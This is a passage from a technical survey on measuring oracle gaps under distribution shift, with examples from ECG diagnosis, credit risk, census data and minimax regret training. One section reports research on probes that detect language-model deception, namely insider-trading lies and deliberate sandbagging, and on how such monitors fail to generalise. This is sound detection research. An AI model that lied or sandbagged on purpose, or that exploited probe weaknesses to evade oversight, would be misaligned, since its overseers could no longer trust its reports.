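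Jeon and colleagues studied a different kind of shift from Le and colleagues. They trained the teacher on source data, then trained the student on the teacher's labels for target data. On the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C, the student did worse than its teacher for 11 of the 19 types of damage, so its PGR was negative. Their proposed method uses several teachers and learns during training which of them to rely on. The MedQA and iWildCam figures in the table are for students trained this way. The iWildCam ceiling may be too high as a reference for new cameras, because Jeon and colleagues divided the photographs at random, so the ceiling model could train on some pictures from a camera and be tested on others from the same one.

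Reporting both differences in points avoids these problems. *MASPRM* (2025) does so for reward models that score the intermediate steps of several language models working together. With a reward model trained on a related dataset, the system's accuracy was on average 5.8 points lower than with one trained on the target dataset, but 7.6 points higher than with a baseline that used the language models' own probabilities.

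### Where deception probes fail

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it played roles that gave it a chance to lie. They tested the probe on three other kinds of deception. In two, the model acts as a trader who has used insider information, and either reports on the trade ("report") or must say whether it used such information ("confirm"). In the third, "sandbagging", the model has instructions to do badly on some tasks. As a reference, they also trained a probe on each of these three targets, using cross-validation to test it only on responses left out of its training. They scored the probes by AUC.

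| Target | Source-trained probe | Target-trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirm | 0.874 | 0.936 or 0.950 | 0.06 or 0.08 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 or 0.950 | 0.23 or 0.24 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.26 |

(Yoo and Skapars give 0.936 and 0.950 for the two insider-trading tests without saying which is which. It makes little difference to the gaps.)

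The source-trained probe looks moderately useful on insider-trading reports and nearly useless on sandbagging, with AUCs 0.10 apart. But its gaps to the target-trained probe are similar on the two tests, and 0.07 or 0.08 of the difference in AUC arises because sandbagging is harder for the target-trained probe too. The target-trained probe still found a good deal of evidence of sandbagging in the model's activations, though an engineer who saw only the first column might conclude that they contain little. The source-trained probe therefore fails mostly because it combines the same activations in a way that suits role-playing and not the other tests.

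Yoo and Skapars then looked for what had gone wrong in the combination. They represented the activations by their 100 principal components, the directions in which activations vary most in the source data. They searched for the components that most improved AUC on the target, but always fitted the weights to source data. With about 15 components, AUC on insider-trading reports rose from 0.706 to 0.929, and with about 14, AUC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. Leaving out misleading components therefore closes most of the gap without fitting any weights to the target. A developer without target labels could not repeat the search.

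To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars showed another language model the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and had it rate how likely the component was to help detect other kinds of deception. A probe using the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Components that the source-trained probe weighted heavily did no better than the full set, which suggests that a component's importance on the source dataset is a poor predictor of its usefulness on other datasets. These results come from one model and one source dataset, and removing ambiguous responses left only 122 in the "confirm" test.

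*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a more extreme failure in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie they were trained on, but one trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on other statements. Reversing its output would have given about 0.72, so the probe had learned a real signal that pointed the wrong way on the new data. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so one direction in the activations works for all of them. Like the mixed-trained models in WILDS, this probe shows that a better predictor exists for each target.

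Two other studies use references that are not trained on target labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained many probes on simple true and false statements, ran all of them on each deception test and reported the best as an "oracle". None of these probes had trained on the target, so the comparison shows what a user could gain by picking a better existing probe. It can miss gains that only training on the target would bring, but choosing the best probe on the test data also inflates the oracle's score. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores a fixed probe twice on new kinds of lie, once after standardizing the activations with the source's averages and spreads and once with the target's. The adjustment needs no target labels, and any improvement shows how much of the gap comes from a change of scale.

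A probe can also transfer perfectly because the training and test data share a format. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUC of 1.000 on lies about other subjects. That is the maximum, so the oracle gap is zero. But all the lies followed the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template. A harder test would use lies in a format absent from the training data.

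### Whether the model or the data lost the information

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checks for this kind of shortcut by training a classifier on the wording alone. On statements that compare two numbers, the classifier tells true from false with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a good probe score there means little. But when trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, no better than guessing. Published probes reached 97% on the same transfer, so the wording can't explain their success.

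Garg calls the score of such a restricted predictor the floor. The ceiling is the best score any predictor could get from the language model's full input. A probe uses only the activations, which the model computes from that input, so it can't do better than the ceiling. The difference between the ceiling and the probe's score is an oracle gap in which the oracle uses the full input. This gap shows how much the activations leave out.

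To calculate the ceiling exactly, Garg trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an invented statistical task. Each example is a set of studies that estimate the same effect. The transformer sees each study's result and sampling error, but not how much the true effects vary between studies. It has to infer that variation to weight the studies properly. Garg probed the transformer for the total weight of the studies, then tested it on data where sampling error was a larger part of the differences between studies. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variation in the total weight that a predictor explains.

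| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (sampling errors only) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling (full input) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Gap to ceiling | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The probe's score fell by 0.24, but the ceiling fell by 0.35 because the shifted data contain less information about how much the effects vary. Garg also reports that the probe covered 82% of the distance from floor to ceiling after the shift, up from 78%. Like PGR, this ratio would be unstable if the floor and ceiling were close together. Here they are far enough apart, and the gap in points leads to the same conclusion.

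The squared error of the transformer's own estimates of the effect nevertheless rose 12 to 15 times under the shift. On the original data, it was within 3% of the error of an oracle that knows the true variation between studies. On the shifted data, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the oracle's. The oracle's own error must therefore have risen roughly five to seven times, so much of the increase came from the task getting harder, but the transformer also fell behind the oracle. Part of that gap may arise because the variation between studies, which the oracle knows, is harder to infer from the shifted data. Measuring the rest would require an oracle with the same inputs as the transformer.

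The best possible score is known exactly only for invented tasks. It is unknown for most of the published probes that Garg examined, so Garg set it to 1. The resulting estimate of how much the activations leave out is either correct or too high.

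## Electrocardiograms, where no oracle could be trained

Blaas and colleagues could calculate the oracle from a formula for their simulated patients, but no formula exists for the real patients they studied next. Those patients' data came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 18,885 people. Their neural network had to detect four kinds of abnormality: conduction disturbance, myocardial infarction (heart attack), hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), and changes in the ST segment and T wave of the trace. One recording can show several of these, so each diagnosis is a separate yes-or-no task. The covariate $V$ was the patient's age, which is recorded for 21,748 of the ECGs.

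### Making the test patients older

The researchers trained one network on the ECG alone and another on the ECG and the patient's age. About a quarter of the training patients were over 74. They drew subsets of the test set in which the share of patients over 74 ranged from 25% to 90%. They averaged each network's results over 10,000 random subsets and repeated the training 100 times.

This averaging removes the random variation from which patients enter a subset and how a training run starts. But every subset comes from the same test patients, so if the older ones happen to be unusually hard to diagnose, the averages will be too low however many subsets the researchers draw.

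They also checked whether the shift matched their first causal structure, in which age affects disease and only the age mix changes. The frequency of each diagnosis within each age group, $P(Y\mid V)$, stayed roughly constant across the test sets for patients under 50, from 50 to 63, from 63 to 74, and over 74. The check could hardly fail here, because the researchers had selected patients only by age, but it could fail at a real second hospital. Even if it succeeded there, sick patients of the same age might have different recordings at the two hospitals, which counting diagnoses can't detect.

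As the test patients became older, AUC and accuracy fell for both networks and all four diagnoses, except for the AUC for conduction disturbance. Including age helped slightly but inconsistently with infarction and conduction disturbance, and it did not lower AUC for any diagnosis. Blaas and colleagues compare this to their second simulated scenario, in which the covariate hardly mattered. Age would also add nothing if the ECG already revealed it, but when they tried to predict age from the ECG, they could explain only 64% of its variance.

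### Harder patients or a worse fit

To measure the loss from shift, the researchers needed an oracle, a network trained on the older mix of patients. They had only about 3,500 training recordings for such a mix, which they considered too few for a network of this size. Without an oracle, they could measure the drop in performance but not the oracle gap.

Accuracy probably fell partly because the older patients are harder to classify. A trivial baseline, which presumably always gives the more common answer, fell from 88% to 84% for hypertrophy and from just under 80% to below 70% for the other diagnoses. The abnormalities are more common in older patients, so always answering "no" is right less often. AUC may have fallen partly because, as in the brain-injury studies, the patients are more alike. Nearly all are over 74, so they differ less in age and in traits related to age.

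According to the theory, a network that has learned $P(Y\mid X,V)$ correctly has no gap on any of the test sets if only the age mix changes. The ECG-only network did almost as well as the one with age. An oracle given only the ECG can't beat one that is also given the patient's age, so if the network with age was close to its oracle, the ECG-only network must have been close to its own. Nearly all of the drop would then be due to difficulty.

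But the network with age may not have been close to its oracle. It was trained on three younger patients for every one over 74, and a network trained mainly on older patients might perform better on their recordings. Blaas and colleagues acknowledge that their network may not have learned to use age correctly. If both networks are equally weak on older patients, comparing them can't reveal it. The experiment supports including age under this kind of shift, but it doesn't show whether retraining would help older patients.

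### Reweighting the training data

When target data are scarce, one option is to give more weight to the source patients who resemble the target. If only the target marginal $P(V)$ changes, weighting each source patient by $w(v)=P_t(v)/P_s(v)$ gives the expected loss on the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[w(V)\,\ell(Y,f(X))]=\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(Y,f(X))].$$

To build a reference this way, researchers weight each training patient's loss by their age group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training population, then retrain. They need the target patients' ages but not their diagnoses. If 90% of target patients and 25% of training patients are over 74, the weight is 0.90/0.25 = 3.6 for patients over 74 and 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 for everyone else.

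Unequal weights make the results noisier, as if the sample were smaller. The effective sample, as a share of the actual one, is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. The average weight is 1, so for this target the share is

$$\frac{1}{0.25\times3.6^2+0.75\times0.13^2}\approx0.31.$$

| Patients over 74 on target | Weight if over 74 | Weight if younger | Effective sample | Left after discarding surplus younger patients |
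|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 75% | 50% |
| 70% | 2.8 | 0.40 | 48% | 36% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.13 | 31% | 28% |

At 90%, reweighting is barely better than discarding most of the younger patients, so it would have done little about the shortage in PTB-XL. The reweighted network would probably have fallen well short of the oracle, which would make the measured gap too small.

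The formula that showed why predictions without $V$ become outdated also offers a way to build a reference from all the training data. It averages the chance of disease over the age groups, whose probabilities change with the target as follows:

$$P_t(v\mid x)\propto P_s(v\mid x)\,w(v).$$

One network estimates the chance of disease from the ECG and age, and another estimates the age group from the ECG. For each new target, researchers multiply the age-group probabilities by the weights, rescale them to sum to 1, and use the results to take a weighted average of the disease probabilities. Suppose a patient's ECG gives a 40% chance that they are over 74, and their chance of disease is 30% if they are and 10% if they aren't. On the source, their overall chance of disease is 18%. On the 90% target, the chance that they are over 74 rises to 95%, and their chance of disease rises to 29%.

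Errors in either network usually make this reference worse, which makes the gap too small. The gap can show how much worse the ECG-only network performs because its predictions reflect the old age mix, but not whether the networks are inaccurate on older patients' recordings. The reference relies on a network that may have the same weakness.

Reweighting also can't supply cases that the source lacks. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example of predicting a model's performance in intensive care from emergency-department data. Some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department, so no weights can represent them.

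Refitting a model on reweighted source data can work well when the source has enough of the underrepresented cases. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used American census data to predict whether people were employed. They trained a model on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, and it was 69% accurate on the general population. Refitting it on the same sample after reweighting raised its accuracy to 80%, so the original model's oracle gap was at least about 11 points.

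### Fine-tuning on a small target sample

If some target cases have labels, researchers can continue training the source network on part of them and test it on the rest. This assumes that what the network learned on the source is still useful, but assumes nothing about what changed. With few labels, the fine-tuned network usually performs worse than the oracle would, so the measured gap is smaller than the true one, as with mixed-to-test training in WILDS. If fine-tuning makes the network worse on the target, the measured gap is negative.

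The 3,500 PTB-XL recordings would be poor fine-tuning data because they come from the training set. Training on them again would be another form of reweighting. New recordings from older patients would add information.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) note in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* that retraining a complex model on limited new data can be a poor choice. They instead use the new labels to train an "audit model" for an easier task, predicting whether the old model's answer is right. They use this model to help construct sets of possible labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability, but it can also help to estimate an oracle gap.

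Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the old model is right about a target case with input $x$. With two classes, the best predictor keeps the old answer when $r(x)$ is at least one half and reverses it otherwise. The oracle gap in accuracy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\max(0,\,1-2r(X))].$$

For example, if the old model is right about 30% of the patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the target, reversing its answers for that group raises overall accuracy by 4 percentage points.

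Researchers can underestimate or overestimate the gap, depending on how they use the audit model. If they reverse the answers it rates as probably wrong and test the result on new cases, the measured gap tends to be too small, because the audit model will miss some errors and reverse some correct answers. If they put its estimates of $r(x)$ straight into the formula, the gap tends to be too large, because the formula counts a gain that doesn't exist whenever an estimate falls below one half by chance.

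### Estimating the best possible error from labels

One can also estimate the oracle's error without training a reference model. With two classes, the Bayes predictor is wrong about input $x$ with probability $\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of disease given $x$. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) therefore collect a probability for each case, called a soft label, and average the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ across cases. The probability can be an expert's judgement or the share of annotators who chose a class.

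One test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, divided into two classes. The lowest possible error was estimated at 3.48%, and a standard network had an error of 3.85% on labels drawn from the same annotators, a gap of about 0.4 percentage points.

For ECGs, several cardiologists would have to diagnose each test recording. The same labels could then be used for every age mix, with each recording's $\min(p,1-p)$ weighted by $w(v)$. If the cardiologists know the patient's age, the result is the error of the oracle with age. To get the best possible AUC, the soft labels can replace the predicted risks in the formula for the model-based c-statistic.

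This method does not restrict the class of models, so the gap includes any advantage that no network of the chosen kind could achieve. The labels can also bias the estimate in either direction.

Estimating the lowest achievable error from only a few labels per recording makes that error look too low and the gap too large. Suppose three cardiologists independently call a recording abnormal with probability one half. They all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an estimated error of 0, and otherwise they split two to one, which gives one third. The estimate averages 25%, but the correct value is 50%. The bias is much smaller for clear cases. If each cardiologist calls the recording abnormal with probability 90%, the estimate averages 9% instead of 10%.

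Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the bias from averaging repeated labels is never upward. They also show that the bias shrinks quickly as the number of labels grows, unless many cases are close to 50-50. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each, their bound on the bias is 0.28 percentage points, compared with 56 for the earlier bound.

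Uncertain annotators cause the opposite error. The people who supplied those 50 labels saw photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so the objects were harder to recognise than when the original labels were chosen. The estimated best error was higher than the 0.05% error of an existing network, so the gap would be negative.

Ushio and colleagues correct for this with isotonic calibration, which needs one label per case from the process that defines the right answer. The method sorts the cases by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the actual labels in squared error. If six recordings, from least to most suspicious, have the diagnoses 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the calibrated probabilities are 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the estimated best error is one sixth.

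They prove that if the soft labels are in the right order, the estimate approaches the true value as the number of cases grows. Calibration alone is not enough. If half the patients are ill and the ECG perfectly separates the ill from the healthy, a soft label of 50% for everyone is calibrated, but it gives a best error of 50% instead of 0.

### How wrong an estimated gap can be

A weak reference model can make the gap look much smaller than it is. Cai and colleagues also trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population. A model fitted on more people of all ages reached 73%, which suggests a gap of 7 points. But the reweighted model in their other experiment reached 80% on the general population. If the two experiments used the same inputs and comparable test data, the gap was at least 14 points.

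The size of the training sets matters too. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) measured oracle gaps for models that predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. One comparison used loans from 2013 as the source and loans from 2016 as the target. The other used only loans from 2013, with debt consolidation loans as the source and loans to pay off credit cards as the target. For each target, the researchers trained a reference model on 80% of its loans and tested both that model and the source-trained model on the remaining 20%.

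| | 2013 to 2016 | Debt consolidation to credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Loans used to train the source model | 134,804 | 80,634 |
| Loans used to train the reference | 234,445 | 26,243 |
| Loans in the shared test | 58,612 | 6,561 |
| Mean gap in AUC | 0.013 | −0.002 |
| Range across models | 0.008 to 0.016 | −0.007 to 0.006 |

The source-trained models ranked the 2016 loans slightly better than they ranked held-out loans from 2013, so a comparison of AUCs would have shown no loss. The gap of 0.013 is small, and some of it may come from the reference having 1.7 times as much training data. In the second comparison, the reference had a third as much data as the source model, so Shoeibi and colleagues don't treat the negative gap as proof that nothing changed.

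As in the test-to-test comparison, training both models on the same number of cases would remove this problem. The audit could have used 134,804 loans from each year and 26,243 of each type. A lender deciding whether to retrain may care more about the gap with all available data, because it would retrain on all of it. If the reference is still improving as its training set grows, the gap is best treated as a lower limit.

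To test how large a shift had to be for their method to detect it, the researchers changed the labels of some of the 2016 loans according to a fixed rule and measured the gap again. Changing 1.5% of the labels gave a mean gap only 0.006 above the gap with the real labels, and changing 9.2% gave one 0.055 above it. A small gap therefore can't rule out a modest change in who defaults.

An estimated gap also needs an uncertainty interval, which should take into account that both models were tested on the same cases. Suppose a trained predictor is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and the reference about 840. Both are right about 770, so the reference alone is right about 70 and the trained predictor alone about 30. Only these 100 patients affect the gap. If $b$ and $c$ are the two numbers and $n$ is the number of patients, the standard error is

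$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{70+30-1.6}}{1000}\approx0.0099.$$

The gap is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 5.9. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate groups of patients would give an interval from 0.6 to 7.4.

For AUC, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set from the old one with replacement, calculate both AUCs on it and record the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. In PTB-XL, they should draw patients rather than recordings, because some patients have more than one recording. The interval reflects only the variation from the choice of test cases, so they should also train both models several times to see how much the gap varies between training runs.

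Shoeibi and colleagues give intervals for individual AUCs but not for the gaps. Scaling those intervals to the size of the shared test sets would give margins of error of about 0.005 for each AUC on the 2016 loans and 0.02 for each on the credit-card loans. The gap over time is therefore probably not due to sampling noise in the test set, but the gap between loan types could easily be zero or somewhat positive.

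Tuning the reference on the test data makes the measured gap too large. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of a reference, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on 400 patients. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points too high on average. This bias is smaller if the versions make mistakes on the same patients. Choosing the version on separate target data avoids the bias.

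### Splitting the drop without a target-trained model

Sometimes there are enough target labels to test a model but not to train one. Cai and colleagues developed DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) for this situation. It divides the change in a model's average loss into three parts by comparing source and target on a "shared distribution" of inputs that are common in both. If an input has frequency $p$ in the source and $q$ in the target, its frequency in the shared distribution is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. For example, if 25% of source patients and 90% of target patients are over 74, then 69% of patients in the shared distribution are over 74.

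Write $R_s(x)$ and $R_t(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input $x$ on source and target, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ for an average over the shared distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]=\big(\mathbb{E}_h[R_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]\big)+\mathbb{E}_h[R_t-R_s]+\big(\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_h[R_t]\big).$$

The first part is large if the inputs common to both places include many that were already hard on the source. The middle part measures how much worse the model does on the same inputs because their labels have changed. The last part is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent on the source.

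Researchers estimate the parts by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, using equal numbers of each. They weight each case by its predicted probability of coming from the other distribution. The model's weighted average losses on the source and target cases estimate the two averages over the shared distribution.

In one case study, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on people in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The three parts of the loss were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. The largest part, 6.3 points, came from changed labels for similar people. The researchers had caused this change by leaving out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they included education and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

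The 6.3 points are not an oracle gap, because labels can change without changing the best prediction, as in the clinic whose diagnoses became noisier. When the best prediction changes, the gap can be larger than the increase in errors. Suppose a model predicts that everyone in some group has a job, and the share who do falls from 60% to 30%. The model's error rate rises by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. The oracle would predict that no one in the group has a job and be wrong 30% of the time, so the gap is 40 points. The nine-point gain from adding education doesn't measure the gap either, because the new model has an extra input. To find the gap for the original inputs, the researchers would have had to train a model on data from Marylanders, leaving out education as an input.

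An oracle gap can exceed the entire drop. In the experiment with too many young people, the three parts of the drop were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points, or 7.5 in total, but the reweighted model gained 11 points on the same population.

The result also depends on which variables the researchers compare. DISDE can use age, for example, instead of all the inputs. For the resampled PTB-XL test sets, the middle part would then be about zero for any model, because source and target have the same mix of patients at any given age. But a model can still have a large gap under such a shift. In the first simulated scenario, the marker-only model was eight points below its oracle when all the patients were older.

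DISDE works only for measures that average a loss over individual cases. That excludes F1 and AUC, which compares pairs of cases. DISDE also requires some overlap between the source and target inputs.

### Without target labels, the shift needs an assumption

Without target labels, researchers can't determine even the trained model's accuracy unless they assume something about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows the source distribution exactly, and how common each input is on the target, can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible value for $P_t(Y\mid X)$. In the PTB-XL experiment, assuming that only the age mix changes is enough.

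Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shift that could be either label shift or covariate shift. In the prevalence example, half the source patients are sick, and the blood marker averages +1 in the sick and −1 in the healthy. Suppose the readings at a new site look like a mixture with 10% centred on +1 and 90% on −1. Under label shift, a tenth of the new patients are sick. Under covariate shift, low readings have become more common, but the probability of sickness at each reading is unchanged.

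| Classifier | Accuracy under label shift | Accuracy under covariate shift | Gap under label shift | Gap under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 8.9 points | 0 |
| Cut at 1.10 | 93.0% | 77.7% | 0 | 6.4 points |

The unlabelled readings are identical in the two cases, so no method can use them to determine which of the two accuracies the second classifier has. The first classifier has the same accuracy in both cases, but its gap could be 8.9 points or zero. Its equal accuracies are an exception to Garg and colleagues' statement that the two errors always differ. Diagnoses would distinguish the two cases, because a patient with a reading of 0.5 has a 23% chance of being sick under label shift and a 73% chance under covariate shift.

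## Training against the highest risk or the largest gap

Developers can also use the oracle gap to train a model. Suppose one model has to serve several hospitals. Ordinary training minimizes its average loss on the source data, which may leave it very inaccurate at one of them. A developer can instead list the targets that matter and train the model to do as well as possible on the worst one. "Worst" can mean the target with the highest loss or the one with the largest gap, and the two definitions can lead to different models.

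### Two objectives and a noisy coin

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes worst-case risk, the highest expected loss over a family of targets $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R_P(f).$$

When the family is a list of groups, such as hospitals or age groups, researchers call this group DRO. Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimax regret optimization, which minimizes the largest regret, the oracle gap in loss:

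$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Big[R_P(f)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(g)\Big].$$

The full example adds a second target to the coin flip described earlier. This target is always 0.1, so it has no noise. The model must make the same guess for both targets, again either 0.3 or 0.6.

| Guess | Loss on constant | Loss on coin | Highest loss | Regret on constant | Regret on coin | Largest regret |
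|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimizing worst-case risk, as DRO does, gives a guess of 0.6, while minimizing the largest regret gives 0.3. Moving from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the loss on the coin by only 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. DRO still gives 0.6 because the coin's noise adds 0.25 to the loss of every guess. This makes the loss on the coin the highest whichever guess the model makes, so the loss on the constant never affects the result.

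A small extension shows how much noise this takes. Suppose the model may guess any number $m$, and the noisy target has mean 0.5 and variance $v$. The losses on the constant and noisy targets are $(m-0.1)^2$ and $(m-0.5)^2+v$. Without noise, minimizing worst-case risk and minimizing worst-case regret both give 0.3, halfway between the two means. With noise, the guess that minimizes worst-case risk rises to $0.3+1.25v$ until it reaches 0.5 at $v=0.16$. Above that variance, which includes a fair coin with $v=0.25$, the constant target no longer affects the guess. The minimax regret guess stays at 0.3 because subtracting the oracle's loss removes $v$.

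The halfway point is a special case of a result in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024). For linear regression on groups whose inputs vary in the same way, the minimax regret solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains every group's best coefficients. The solution depends on the groups whose best coefficients differ most, however noisy those groups are. The paper also proves that a single group can determine the solution only if all groups have the same best coefficients.

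### A case where minimax regret does worse

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO makes what they call arguably the right choice. It has three models and two targets. (The 0.51 stands for any number slightly above 0.5.)

| Model | Loss on target A | Loss on target B | Highest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

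Minimax regret selects model 2, while DRO selects model 3. Model 2 is 0.01 better than model 3 on target A but 0.50 worse on target B.

Model 1 causes the problem because it is useless on target B, but its perfect score on target A raises the other two models' regret there. Without it, the largest regret is 0.50 for model 2 and 0.01 for model 3, so minimax regret selects model 3. The choice between two models thus depends on a third that nobody would use, a familiar weakness of minimax regret in decision theory. Agarwal and Zhang expect such cases when the best models for different targets differ greatly, possibly because some of them overfit.

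### What the guarantee requires

Developers may have labelled data only from the source. Agarwal and Zhang therefore describe each target by a set of weights $w$ on the source cases, as in the electrocardiogram example, and use them to estimate any model's regret there. They prove that, with high probability, the model $\hat f$ with the smallest estimated worst regret satisfies, for every target $w$ in the family,

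$$\mathrm{Regret}_w(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\max_{w'}\mathrm{Regret}_{w'}(f)+O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of source cases and $B$ is the largest weight. (This simplified form leaves out the complexity of the model class and the number of targets, which enters only through its logarithm.)

The proof requires a finite list of targets and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the prediction. It also requires a limit on the weights, so no target may contain cases that never occur in the source. Even then, the guarantee is useful only if some model in the class has small regret on every target. If the best predictions for different targets conflict, the first term on the right is large.

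The corresponding guarantee for DRO is that the loss on every target is at most the lowest achievable worst-case loss, plus estimation error. Suppose two targets have the same mean but variances of 0.01 and 0.20. Minimax regret guarantees a loss close to 0.01 on the lower-variance target, while DRO guarantees only that the loss there is at most about 0.20.

Minimax regret can also need less data than DRO. With squared error and a convex class of models, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Agarwal and Zhang prove that DRO's worst-case risk cannot always converge this quickly under the same conditions. Regret compares two models on the same cases, so much of the noise cancels.

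A guarantee that holds for every group in a list also holds for every mixture of those groups. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves this for regret. With two groups, it follows from the plot described earlier, in which a fixed predictor's accuracy is a straight line and the oracle's can only be straight or bend upwards. The gap between them is therefore largest at one end of the range.

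If the inputs have the same distribution in every group, the regret guarantee also covers new groups whose average outcome at each input is a fixed mixture of the known groups' averages. A guarantee on squared error does not extend to these new groups without further assumptions, because they can be noisier than all the known ones.

Developers must also decide how large the family should be. DRO commonly uses every distribution within a certain distance of the source. Li and colleagues bound the resulting model's excess loss on the actual target. One part of the bound falls as the distance grows, because the family comes closer to including the target, while another rises because the model is trained against more shifts that never happen. They find that DRO works well when developers know roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction.

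### Finding the minimax regret model

Agarwal and Zhang treat training as a game between a player who chooses the model and an opponent who chooses how much weight each target gets. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each target, train a model on the reweighted source data and record its loss as the reference.
2. Give every target equal weight.
3. Train a model to minimize the weighted average loss over the targets.
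4. Calculate this model's regret on each target. Multiply the target's weight by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{regret}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then choose one of the resulting models at random.

In the coin example, equal weights give the guess 0.3. This guess has regret only on the coin, so the coin's weight rises. Once the weight passes seven eighths, training gives 0.6, which has a large regret on the constant, so the weight falls again. In the long run, the algorithm guesses 0.3 about seven times in eight. Its average regret is then about 0.026 on each target, slightly below the 0.03 regret on the coin from always guessing 0.3.

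The algorithm takes a lot of computation. To make its optimization error as small as the error from limited data, Agarwal and Zhang set the number of rounds to about $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of source cases. With 10,000 cases, this would require training 100 million models.

They also propose a rescaled version that divides each target's regret by a number that grows with the target's weights. A target with large weights depends heavily on a few source cases, so its regret is harder to estimate. In the basic version, the target whose regret is hardest to estimate sets the error term for every target. Suppose the largest weight is 2 on one target and 50 on another, the loss is squared error, and a single model is optimal on both. The basic error term is proportional to $50/n$ on both targets, while rescaling lowers it to $2/n$ on the first.

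*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) speeds up training by updating the shared model and one reference model per group with each new batch of cases, instead of fully retraining them. The method was tested on census records of 48,842 people in six groups defined by race and gender, using a linear model to predict whether income exceeded a threshold. It brought the largest regret down to 0.03 in 20.4 seconds, compared with 141.6 seconds for Agarwal and Zhang's procedure. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Gu and Xu, 2024) gives an algorithm for models whose loss can be calculated but whose gradients can't. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

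With very many groups, training one reference model per group may still take too much compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single reference model for all groups in that case. The differences from that model are no longer oracle gaps, though. If the shared reference does badly on some group, the trained model's gap there looks small, and training gives the group too little weight.

### Evidence from real data

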